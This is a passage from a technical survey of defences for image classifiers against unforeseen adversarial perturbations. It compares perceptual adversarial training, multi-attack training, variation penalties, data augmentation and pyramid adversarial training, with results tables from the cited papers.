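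Laidlaw and colleagues' own data partly support this. On ImageNet-100, LPA succeeded on nearly every image where an L2 attack or a warp succeeded. But on CIFAR-10, the average LPIPS distance of the test attacks exceeded the training bound by 76% for the self-bounded version and 13% for the AlexNet version. So the networks also resisted many changes larger than the nominal limit, though Fast-LPA overran that limit during training, so the range of changes they trained on was larger than the limit suggests.

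The objection may not matter much to a defender, because PAT is meant to provide a training set that contains most of the attacks people will try. But if the objection holds, PAT's success is weaker evidence that robustness carries over to attacks unlike the training attack. Dai's team also proposed a penalty on feature change, which raised PAT's UA2 from 26.2 to 29.5 in Kaufmann's test.

### Attacks on the distance itself

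LPIPS is computed with a neural network, so an attacker can fool it as they would fool a classifier. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for pixel changes of at most 0.05 (about 13/255) that maximize the LPIPS distance. On nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image, the distance exceeded 0.5, which they take as the point where people can see a difference.

The threshold is less exact than that. In the human study, people noticed between 9% and 27% of the images at a bound of 0.5. The pixel changes may also be visible, since workers noticed 39% of L∞ changes at 8/255, a smaller budget. Those images came from attacks on hardened classifiers, and such attacks tend to leave more visible marks. Still, the altered pictures in the paper plainly show the same objects as the originals. An LPIPS bound therefore excludes some harmless changes, and PAT may never train on them.

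Ghazanfari and colleagues built R-LPIPS, a more robust version of LPIPS. They kept AlexNet fixed and retrained only the weights LPIPS gives to its filters, using a dataset in which people had picked which of two distorted copies of an image was closer to the original. During training, an L∞ attack altered one of the copies. The improvement was modest. For copies distorted by neural networks, LPIPS matched people's choices 83.5% of the time without an attack and 70.0% when an attack altered one copy by up to 8/255, while R-LPIPS scored 83.0% and 75.2%. For colour distortions there was no gain under the same attack (58.7% for LPIPS and 58.0% for R-LPIPS).

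They then attacked PAT networks on CIFAR-10 with the bound of 0.5 measured in R-LPIPS. Under LPA, accuracy fell from 2.1% to 0.0% for the self-bounded network and from 9.8% to 0.2% for the AlexNet-bounded one. Perceptual PGD caused a larger drop, from 26.6% to 4.3% for the AlexNet-bounded network. They concluded that PAT is highly vulnerable to these attacks.

This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because 0.5 in R-LPIPS is probably a looser limit than 0.5 in LPIPS. R-LPIPS barely reacts to small pixel changes, so the same limit permits larger ones. Even when Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked R-LPIPS directly with pixel changes of 0.05, its values stayed far below 0.5. They judged the resulting attacks invisible from example pictures and ran no human study, so it is unknown whether attacks at the two limits are equally noticeable. They left training with R-LPIPS in place of LPIPS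 to future work.

### Distances from larger pretrained networks

AlexNet is a very small network by current standards. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, derived distances from much larger pretraining. Their distance between two images is √(1 − s), where s is the cosine similarity of the vectors that a CLIP or DINO image network produces for them. (DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2.) To harden the network, they fine-tuned it on ImageNet with the loss

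max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂²

where φ_orig is the original network and φ the one in training. The loss keeps the vector for an attacked image close to the vector that the original network gave the clean one, and it needs no labels.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each distance agreed with people's choices on NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images for which people chose which of two pictures was more like a third. Guessing would score 50, and an attacker can push the score below that.

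| Image network | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, hardened | 91.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, hardened | 87.2 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| DINO ViT-B/16, hardened | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 |

Adversarial training raised clean accuracy for every network here, although it usually lowers it. The fine-tuning used only L∞ attacks, so the L2 column is a small test of whether robustness carries over to another norm, and for the hardened networks it did. The larger CLIP network did worse than the smaller one on every measure, but size may not be the cause because the two had different pretraining data.

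PAT could not use these distances without adjustment. People judging NIGHTS compare things like pose, colour and the number of objects, so two quite different photographs can count as close. A bound on such a distance might allow easily visible changes, and it would have to be small enough to preserve the image's class. On the dataset behind LPIPS, where people compare distorted copies of the same picture, the hardened networks in the table matched human judgments 14% to 24% of the time under the L∞ attack, well below chance. Croce and colleagues used their distances for image retrieval and for filtering unsafe images, where an attacker has an obvious motive. Under an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, their hardened CLIP still detected 75% of unsafe images, while the competing distances detected less than 40%.

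### Larger classifiers

Laidlaw's and Kaufmann's results for PAT all come from ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which Kaufmann and colleagues chose to save computation. Full ImageNet has ten times as many classes, so the original recipe would take about 200 days on one GPU of the kind Laidlaw's team used, or less than a week on 32. That is expensive for a university group but not for a large laboratory.

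The perceptual distance should also account for a smaller share of the compute as the classifier grows. When AlexNet computes the distance, ten steps of Fast-LPA take 31 forward passes, but only ten go through the classifier and the rest go through AlexNet. For a large vision transformer, a PAT step would therefore take about as much compute as ten steps of PGD. The number of steps adds more compute than the distance does, since Singh and colleagues needed only two per batch for L∞ training on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 experiments all used ten steps, so they don't show whether Fast-LPA would still find useful images in two.

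## Training against several attacks at once and penalising feature change

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses one large perturbation set that covers many kinds of change. A developer who can name the likely attacks can instead train on all of them directly. Another option is to train on a single attack and penalise large changes in the network's outputs under it, in the hope that the outputs will also change less under unforeseen attacks.

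### The average and maximum losses

Suppose the developer lists n attacks with perturbation sets S₁ to Sₙ. Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two training losses for an image x with label y:

L_avg = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L_max = max over i of [ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Training with the average loss and training with the maximum loss both start by running every attack on every image, so the compute needed for the attacks grows in proportion to their number. The network learns from all n altered copies of an image under the average loss, but only from the copy with the highest loss under the maximum loss. The maximum loss matches union accuracy, since it assumes an attacker who tries every attack on each image. Training one network per attack and combining them is not a reliable alternative,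 because the combination may resist none of the attacks.

### Robustness to one attack at the expense of another

In the artificial task where resistance to L∞ changes conflicts with resistance to shifts, it also conflicts with resistance to L1 changes. Suppose the strong number usually equals the class y (+1 or −1), and each of the d faint numbers has mean ηy, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

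An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong number, but the faint numbers add up to about α√d, so the same budget hardly changes their sum when d is large. A classifier therefore has to rely on the faint numbers to resist L1 attacks, but an L∞ budget of only 2η makes all of them lean towards the wrong class. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier for this task has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

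The conflict between robustness to different attacks is milder on real images. Wide ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks at 4/255 and L1 attacks at about 7.8, and their accuracy was measured on 1,000 test images.

| Training | Union accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 16.4 | 44.9 |
| L1 only | 53.1 | 60.0 |
| Both, average loss | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Both, maximum loss | 61.1 | 64.1 |
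| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2 | 68.6 |

The last row comes from the two specialised networks, which scored 71.0% on L∞ and 66.2% on L1. A single network that matched both scores would have a union accuracy of 66.2% if every image it failed on under L∞ was also one it failed on under L1. Joint training fell about five points short of that. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they did not learn features that resist both attacks.

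An attacker can also mix two methods, using part of the budget allowed for each. Combining a partial rotation and shift with a partial L∞ change cut the accuracy of a network trained on both attacks from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ with L1 had a smaller effect, cutting accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits a proof that, for a linear classifier, mixtures of Lp attacks are no stronger than the separate attacks. Because attacks can be mixed, union accuracy can overstate robustness even when the attacker uses only methods on the list.

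Joint training can also cause gradient masking. Networks trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits in which most pixels are exactly 0, learned to ignore pixel values below the L∞ budget. This makes small L∞ changes useless. An L1 or L2 attacker can still push a few pixels past that threshold, but PGD never finds the change because the gradient below the threshold is zero. The training attacks therefore failed and the training loss was low, while attacks that need no gradient reduced accuracy to about 50%.

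### Merging the attacks into one search

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trace part of the difficulty to the search. Each PGD run explores its own perturbation set and ignores the room that the other sets allow. Their method, multi steepest descent, runs a single search over all the sets:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current change δ.
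2. For each norm, take the step that raises the loss fastest under that norm, and project the result into that norm's budget.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and continue from there.

The search can switch from an L∞ step to an L1 step and back. All the norms use the same gradient, so each step needs only one backward pass, plus a forward pass for each candidate. This takes less computation than separate attacks of the same length.

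The tests used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. They included many attacks per norm, some of which don't use gradients. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| All three, maximum loss | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
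| All three, average loss | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Union accuracy for multi steepest descent is only one point below its L∞ accuracy, so nearly every image the network classifies correctly under the L∞ attacks is also classified correctly under the others. The network trained on L∞ alone is 50.7% accurate against L∞ attacks, which is a rough ceiling for union accuracy. The three norms conflict only slightly at these budgets, and most of the shortfall under the other two losses probably comes from poor optimisation.

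The simpler losses were also unpredictable. The average loss did better than the maximum loss on CIFAR-10 but worse on MNIST, where its union accuracy was 34.9%, compared with 42.1% for the maximum loss and 58.4% for multi steepest descent. The maximum loss exceeded 40% on MNIST in only a tenth of the training configurations that Maini and colleagues tried.

### Attacks outside the list

Good union accuracy over a list of attacks is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks, because neither loss includes images from outside the listed sets. The early edition of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper tests whether a longer list still helps against other attacks. It compares ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-100 against L∞ and L2 together, using the maximum loss, with networks trained against L2 alone. L∞ budgets are in steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

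| L2 budget | Added L∞ budget | Clean, L2 alone | Clean, both | mUAR, L2 alone | mUAR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 33.3 | 33.6 |
| 2.4 | 2 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| 4.7 | 4 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| 9.4 | 8 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 50.7 | 50.8 |
| 18.8 | 16 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

The best joint network scores 50.9 and the best L2 network scores 50.7, but the joint network takes twice the computation and its clean accuracy is 8.4 points lower.

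A likely reason is that the two sets overlap. In every row, an L∞ attack that changes every value by the full L∞ budget has an L2 size only about 1.3 times the L2 budget, so training against the second attack adds little to training against the first.

Pairing L∞ with less similar attacks gave worse results, even on the attacks used in training. At the largest budget, a network trained on L1 alone had UAR scores of 87 on L1 and 59 on L∞. Adding L∞ attacks at ε = 8 to its training lowered these scores to 62 and 44. Results with elastic warps were erratic. One joint network scored 35 on L∞ and 65 on elastic, while another, with both budgets doubled, scored 69 and 43. These results resemble the uneven trade-offs Maini's team found with the maximum loss, and a better joint search might have avoided them. The early team reported no mUAR for these pairs, so their effect on unseen attacks is unknown.

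### The Meta Noise Generator

In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020), Divyam Madaan, Jinwoo Shin and Sung Ju Hwang also train a classifier on several Lp attacks, but they use only one attack at a time.

1. Draw one attack at random from the list and use it to make an attacked image x_adv.
2. Give the clean image and some random numbers z to a second network g, the Meta Noise Generator. Add its output to the image and project the result into the budget of the same attack, which gives x_aug = Π[x + g(z, x)].
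3. Update the classifier to lower the loss

L_cls(x_adv, y) + β · L_ac(p_clean, p_adv, p_aug)

The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The second, the consistency loss, is weighted by β and pushes the classifier's predictions for the clean, attacked and generated versions of the image to agree. The classifier needs only one attack per image, so the compute spent on attacks doesn't grow with the number of attack types, although training the generator takes extra compute.

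The later version of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper reports that this method greatly improves robustness to attacks not used in training on CIFAR-10-UA, the CIFAR-10 version of their suite.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| L2, stated budget 2 | 95.5 | 21.4 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 86.5 | 39.8 |
| Meta Noise Generator | 88.9 | 51.1 |

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The body of the paper compares 51.1 with 21.4, which it calls the best Lp result, for a gain of almost 30 points. The appendix compares 51.1 with 39.8, a gain of 11.3 points, and its table supports this comparison. The L2 network in the paper's other CIFAR-10 comparison scored higher than either baseline, at 45.8, and Lp training on generated images matched the generator's score with higher clean accuracy. The paper doesn't report results for the generator trained on those extra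 images, so the gains from the generator and the extra images might add up.

The method still carries over well to the eight core attacks, none of which is an Lp attack. The test doesn't show whether this comes from the list of attacks, the generated noise or the consistency loss. The early edition's results suggest that the list is unlikely to be the cause, at least for L∞ and L2. Kaufmann and colleagues left tests on full ImageNet to future work.

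### Bounding the loss under an unseen attack

The consistency loss keeps a network's predictions steady under its training attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, gives a theoretical argument for why this might also help against other attacks. The paper calls the training attack the source, S, and the test-time attack the target, T, and assumes that T allows everything in S and more. The argument still applies to a new attack A that doesn't include S, because T can be defined as the union of S and A, and any upper limit on the loss under T also holds under A.

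They split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top part g, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h under an attack N is the greatest distance between the features of two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images:

V(h, N) = E over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

The bound needs two smoothness assumptions. Moving the features by a distance t changes the scores by at most σt, and moving the scores by t changes the loss by at most ρt.

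1. For one image, let x₁ be the worst version in T and x₂ the worst version in S. Both are in T, because T contains S.
2. The features of x₁ and x₂ are no further apart than the largest distance that T allows.
3. The loss at x₁ therefore exceeds the loss at x₂ by at most ρσ times that distance.

Averaging over images gives

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

where L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses under the two attacks. A network whose features stay put under T can't do much worse under T than under S.

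The developer doesn't know T and can't measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues close the gap by assuming an expansion function s, which limits the target variation in terms of the source variation:

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the developer might train

The function must increase, must never be smaller than its input, and must shrink to zero as its input does. With it, the bound becomes

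L_T − L_S ≤ ρσ · s(V(h, S))

and the right-hand side depends on the network only through something the developer can measure. Lowering V(h, S) lowers the bound for every target that has an expansion function, even if nobody knows what s is.

Such a function doesn't always exist. If S contains only the unaltered image, as in ordinary training, V(h, S) is zero for every network while V(h, T) can be anything, so no s works. For a linear feature extractor h(x) = Wx + b, doubling an Lp budget doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v works. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear s also exists between different Lp norms if W doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others.

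They have no such proof for neural networks. They measured variation in 315 ResNet-18 checkpoints for each of two source attacks on CIFAR-10. In all four pairings of source and target attack, a straight line with a small slope lay above every point. But an expansion function has to hold for every network the developer might train, and the pairings involved only L∞ and L2. They give no similar evidence for warps or snow.

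Dai and colleagues also warn that the bound can be loose and may predict losses poorly. A cross-entropy loss of 0.7 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of only about 50%, so a bound that allows an increase of several units gives no useful guarantee of accuracy.

### The variation penalty

The training objective follows from the bound. To keep L_T small, the developer lowers the loss under the source and the variation under the source together:

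min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ { max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of L(f(x′), yᵢ) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ }

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For an Lp source, PGD estimates the second maximum by moving two copies of the image apart at the same time. In the main experiments h is the whole network, so the penalty acts on the class scores.

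The table shows results, in per cent, for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The source attacks are L2 with radius 0.5 and L∞ with radius 8/255. In the L∞ and warp columns, an image counts as correct only if the model also classifies it correctly under the source attack. The union adds an L2 attack with radius 1 and a recolouring attack.

| Dataset and source | λ | Clean | Source | L∞, 12/255 | Warp | Union |
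|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 0 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 1 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 6.8 |
| ImageNette, L∞ | 0 | 80.6 | 49.6 | 32.4 | 34.3 | 25.7 |
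| ImageNette, L∞ | 0.1 | 78.0 | 50.8 | 35.6 | 42.4 | 31.8 |

The gains on warps are the most interesting, because a warp is quite unlike the Lp changes the networks trained on. The penalty lowers clean accuracy every time, by ten points for L∞ training on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues compare networks with the same source attack, reasoning that the developer has already chosen it. Training at a larger budget also lowers clean accuracy, and the table doesn't show whether a larger budget or the penalty gives more robustness to the larger L∞ attack.

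They also added the penalty to PAT on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-50s and the AlexNet version of LPIPS. LPA is the Lagrangian perceptual attack at a bound of 0.5, and the union covers the attacks in the last four columns.

| Training bound | λ | Clean | Union | LPA | Warp | Recolour | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 38.8 | 44.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 31.4 | 37.1 |
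| 1 | 0 | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 29.4 | 35.1 |

Training with the penalty at the smaller bound gives union accuracy within three points of plain PAT at the larger bound, and clean accuracy 13.5 points higher. The result is sensitive to λ. With λ = 0.05 at the same bound, union accuracy was only 3.7%. At the larger bound, the penalty hardly changes union accuracy but triples accuracy under LPA. That network's accuracy is 30.8% under LPA and 56.9% under Perceptual PGD, a weaker search within the same LPIPS limit, so a search stronger than LPA might well lower accuracy further.

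In an independent test by Kaufmann and colleagues on ImageNet-100, the penalty raised PAT's UA2 from 26.2 to 29.5 but lowered its clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it had barely reduced PAT's clean accuracy. The best L2 network is closer to penalised PAT in clean accuracy, at 71.6%, but its UA2 is 4.5 points lower. Penalised PAT has the highest UA2 of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s in the test, although it still mislabels about seven in ten attacked images.

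### Rejecting attacked images

A classifier can also decline to answer, which is the aim of the confidence-calibrated adversarial training that David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele published in 2020. According to Dai and colleagues, it extends adversarial training by letting the classifier abstain on certain inputs, so that training on L∞ attacks also protects against stronger ones, including larger Lp attacks. A classifier can reject an image when its confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class, falls below a threshold.

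Rejecting an adversarial image is easier than labelling it correctly, because the network only has to give low confidence on an unfamiliar warp or pattern, without identifying what the picture shows. But a high confidence threshold also rejects ordinary images, and a classifier that rejected everything would never make a mistake, so any robustness figure should be reported with the share of clean images rejected. Testing also requires a different attack, because ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the correct class, whereas an attack on a classifier that can reject images must push its confidence in a wrong class above the threshold.

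UA2 doesn't define how to score a rejected image. Counting it as an error would penalise the defence for working as intended, and leaving it out would make the score incomparable with those of other models. None of the models that Kaufmann and colleagues list from earlier work were trained this way, so their results don't show how well the approach handles snow, warps or wood grain. Rejection is better suited to a content filter, which can pass a doubtful picture to a human moderator, than to a system that must act on every image.

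## Data augmentation compared with adversarial training

Nearly every defence so far runs an attack on each training batch, which multiplies the compute needed for training and usually lowers clean accuracy. Data augmentation takes less compute. It alters the training images at random, without using the network's gradients, so that the network learns from more varied images. Random cropping and flipping are routine, but some methods change the images much more.

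- AugMix applies short random chains of simple operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours, to several copies of it. It averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. An optional consistency term in the loss pushes the network towards similar predictions for the original and the augmented versions.
- DeepAugment passes the image through a second network, one built to reproduce or sharpen pictures, after randomly damaging its weights or activations. The output shows the same object with strange colours, smears and textures.
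- Stylized ImageNet repaints each photograph in the style of a random painting. Texture then says little about the class, so the network has to rely more on shape.
- Mixup averages two images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. Both mix the labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat.
- Moex changes the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. At one layer it replaces the mean and standard deviation of an image's activations with those of another image, and it mixes the labels too.
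- PixMix blends the image several times with fractals and other intricate synthetic pictures, by adding or multiplying pixel values.

### Why random training leaves rare failures

Augmentation lowers the average loss over random changes, while adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst change the attacker can find. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) compares the two using Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to each pixel value. For an image with n values, noise with standard deviation σ almost always has an L2 length close to σ√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8.

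Random noise with an L2 length of 2.8 typically moves a 32×32 colour image by only 0.05 along the direction that raises the loss fastest, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 moves the image by the full 0.1 in the harmful direction, with a change 28 times shorter than the noise. The gap is wider for larger images. To move an ImageNet image by 5 in the worst direction, random noise would need a length of about 1,940, which is five times the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. Training on many random variations can therefore give a network very little exposure to the changes that an optimiser finds.

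The same arithmetic suggests that adversarial training with a tiny budget could protect against much larger random corruptions. Kireev and colleagues found such protection on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, where the corruptions have an L2 norm about ten times the training budget of 0.1.

When every training image had noise with σ = 0.05, the network's loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and higher on clean images. Adding noise to only half of each batch largely fixed this and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training did not have this problem, probably because the attacker can choose changes of any size up to the budget.

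### ImageNet-C and UA2 rank the methods differently

Kaufmann and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s ranked in opposite orders under random and optimised attacks. The table adds these models' ImageNet-C errors and three augmentation methods. ImageNet-C error is relative to AlexNet, which scores 100. Lower is better for ImageNet-C error, and higher is better in the other two columns.

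| Training | ImageNet-C error | Random attacks | Optimised attacks (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| L2, 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

(The caption of the paper's table says that ImageNet-C results correlate with results on the optimised attacks. The numbers support the body of the paper, which says the opposite.)

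DeepAugment has the lowest error on ImageNet-C and L2 training has the highest, but L2 training's UA2 is more than four times DeepAugment's. Part of L2 training's high error comes from its low clean accuracy, since that network mislabels 44% of unaltered images, compared with 24% for the standard one. Even among the three augmentation methods, low ImageNet-C error doesn't predict high UA2, as Mixup has both the highest error and the highest UA2.

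CutMix and Moex both score 6.0 on UA2, higher than Mixup, with clean accuracies of 78.6% and 79.1%. DeepAugment combined with AugMix scores only 1.8. In the table that reports these results, the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 1.0 instead of 1.6, and CutMix scores 6.1 in another table. Kaufmann and colleagues don't explain these differences, which are small compared with the gain of about five points from CutMix or Moex.

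All three methods that mix labels (Mixup, CutMix and Moex) score higher than the methods that only alter the picture. Mixed labels may discourage extreme confidence and make the loss change more smoothly around each image. Alternatively, they may only make the gradients less useful to PGD. A stronger search over the hidden variables would help distinguish these explanations.

Nearly two-thirds of CutMix's gain comes from two attacks. Its accuracy rises from 4.4% to 17.9% on elastic and from 6.3% to 15.5% on wood. On elastic it beats both adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which score about 12%. But all three networks keep between 21% and 23% of their clean accuracy under this attack, so the CutMix network leads because its clean accuracy is higher. It does poorly on JPEG (0.2%), glitch (2.5%) and snow (3.0%), where the L2-trained network does far better.

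### Augmentation in the early suite

Augmentation does better in the early edition of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper, which reports these scores for ResNet-50s without adversarial training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a small patch of each training image, and the attack columns are UAR scores.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Elastic | JPEG | Fog | Snow | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2 | 24.9 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
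| Stylized ImageNet | 94.6 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 93.6 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| AugMix | 95.1 | 38.8 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 23.2 |

AugMix adds ten points of mUAR, while pretraining on about a billion images added less to a larger network in the same test. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those of the early edition's adversarially trained networks, which learned only the 100 classes of ImageNet-100. The networks in the table learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes from about ten times as many images, and the early team ignored their outputs for the 900 classes not in the test. This difference in training and testing explains much of their higher clean accuracy, since a standard network trained on the 100 classes alone scored 86.7%. The effect on mUAR is probably smaller, because the two standard networks, one from each training set, score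 13.2 and 14.0.

A rough comparison still favours adversarial training. L2 training with a budget of only 0.6 gave an mUAR of 27.1 and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. The early team wrote that augmentation, unlike adversarial defences, doesn't lower clean accuracy much, but in their own results mild adversarial training doesn't either.

Fog is the main exception. L2 training gave no substantial gain there, whereas AugMix raised the UAR score from 15.8 to 28.6. L2 training also did not help against random fog. In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C tests, it improved average accuracy in each of the four corruption groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) but lowered accuracy on two individual corruptions, fog and reduced contrast. This fits the suggestion that adversarially trained networks rely on strong contrasts.

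### Small budgets for random corruptions

The high ImageNet-C errors of adversarially trained networks come partly from the perturbation budget used in training. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies used published robust models without adjusting this budget. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several L∞ budgets. A standard network had 74.6% accuracy on corrupted images, one trained at 1/255 had 82.7%, and one trained at the usual 8/255 had 73.8%.

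By contrast, UA2 rose with every increase in budget that Kaufmann and colleagues tried, so no single budget is likely to be best for both random corruptions and optimised attacks.

The next table compares ResNet-18s trained with either small-budget adversarial training or AugMix. Values are percentages, and corrupted accuracy is averaged over 15 corruptions at five severities.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
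|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| L∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| AugMix with consistency | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with consistency, and RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

RLAT, Kireev and colleagues' own method, is a fast approximation to adversarial training within an LPIPS bound. PAT searches for an altered image whose activations stay close to the original's. RLAT instead perturbs the activations at several layers directly, each within its own L2 limit, whether or not any real image could produce them, so it needs only one gradient step. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT, 9.4 hours with PAT and 0.8 hours with standard training.

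Adversarial training adds about nine points of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but at most 1.3 points on ImageNet-100. AugMix adds almost 12 points on ImageNet-100, so it is clearly the better choice for random corruptions of larger images. Adding RLAT to AugMix gains another 1.8 points but lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Kireev and colleagues tuned each method's main settings on the same 15 corruptions they tested on, which could inflate all the scores, but they report the same results when tuning on separate corruptions.

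In Kireev and colleagues' test, PAT did worse than standard training, with 45.2% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images and only 71.5% on clean ones. Laidlaw and colleagues' better result for PAT came from a measure that leaves out errors on clean images. Kireev and colleagues tested a PAT ResNet-50 with a bound meant for optimised attacks, so a smaller bound might have done better.

### Pyramid adversarial training

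Adversarial training can also serve purely as a form of augmentation. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) trained a vision transformer on clean and attacked images together. A pixel attack with a large budget can destroy the object, whereas a change in brightness can alter every pixel strongly and leave the object recognisable. Their attack therefore allows large changes as long as they are coarse:

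x′ = C₁( x + Σₛ mₛ · C_ε(δₛ) )

C₁ keeps pixel values within the normal range, and C_ε limits each entry of δₛ to 6/255. At scale s, δₛ has one value per colour channel for each s × s square of pixels. The scales are 32, 16 and 1, with multipliers mₛ of 20, 10 and 1. The attacker can shift a 32 × 32 block by up to 120 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, a 16 × 16 block by up to 60, and a single pixel by up to 6.

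One training step goes as follows.

1. Apply ordinary random augmentation to the image.
2. Pick a random label, and run five gradient steps on all the δₛ to push the network towards it. When the attack pushed away from the true label instead, the network learned to read the answer from the perturbation.
3. Update the weights on the sum of the clean loss and the attacked loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, switches off the same units for both copies.

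The study compared adversarial training with random changes of the same two shapes. All the networks are ViT-B/16s trained on ImageNet with heavy ordinary augmentation. ImageNet-R is a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Added to training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.9 | 52.5 | 38.2 |
| Random pixel changes | 79.7 | 52.8 | 39.0 |
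| Random pyramid changes | 80.1 | 52.5 | 39.8 |
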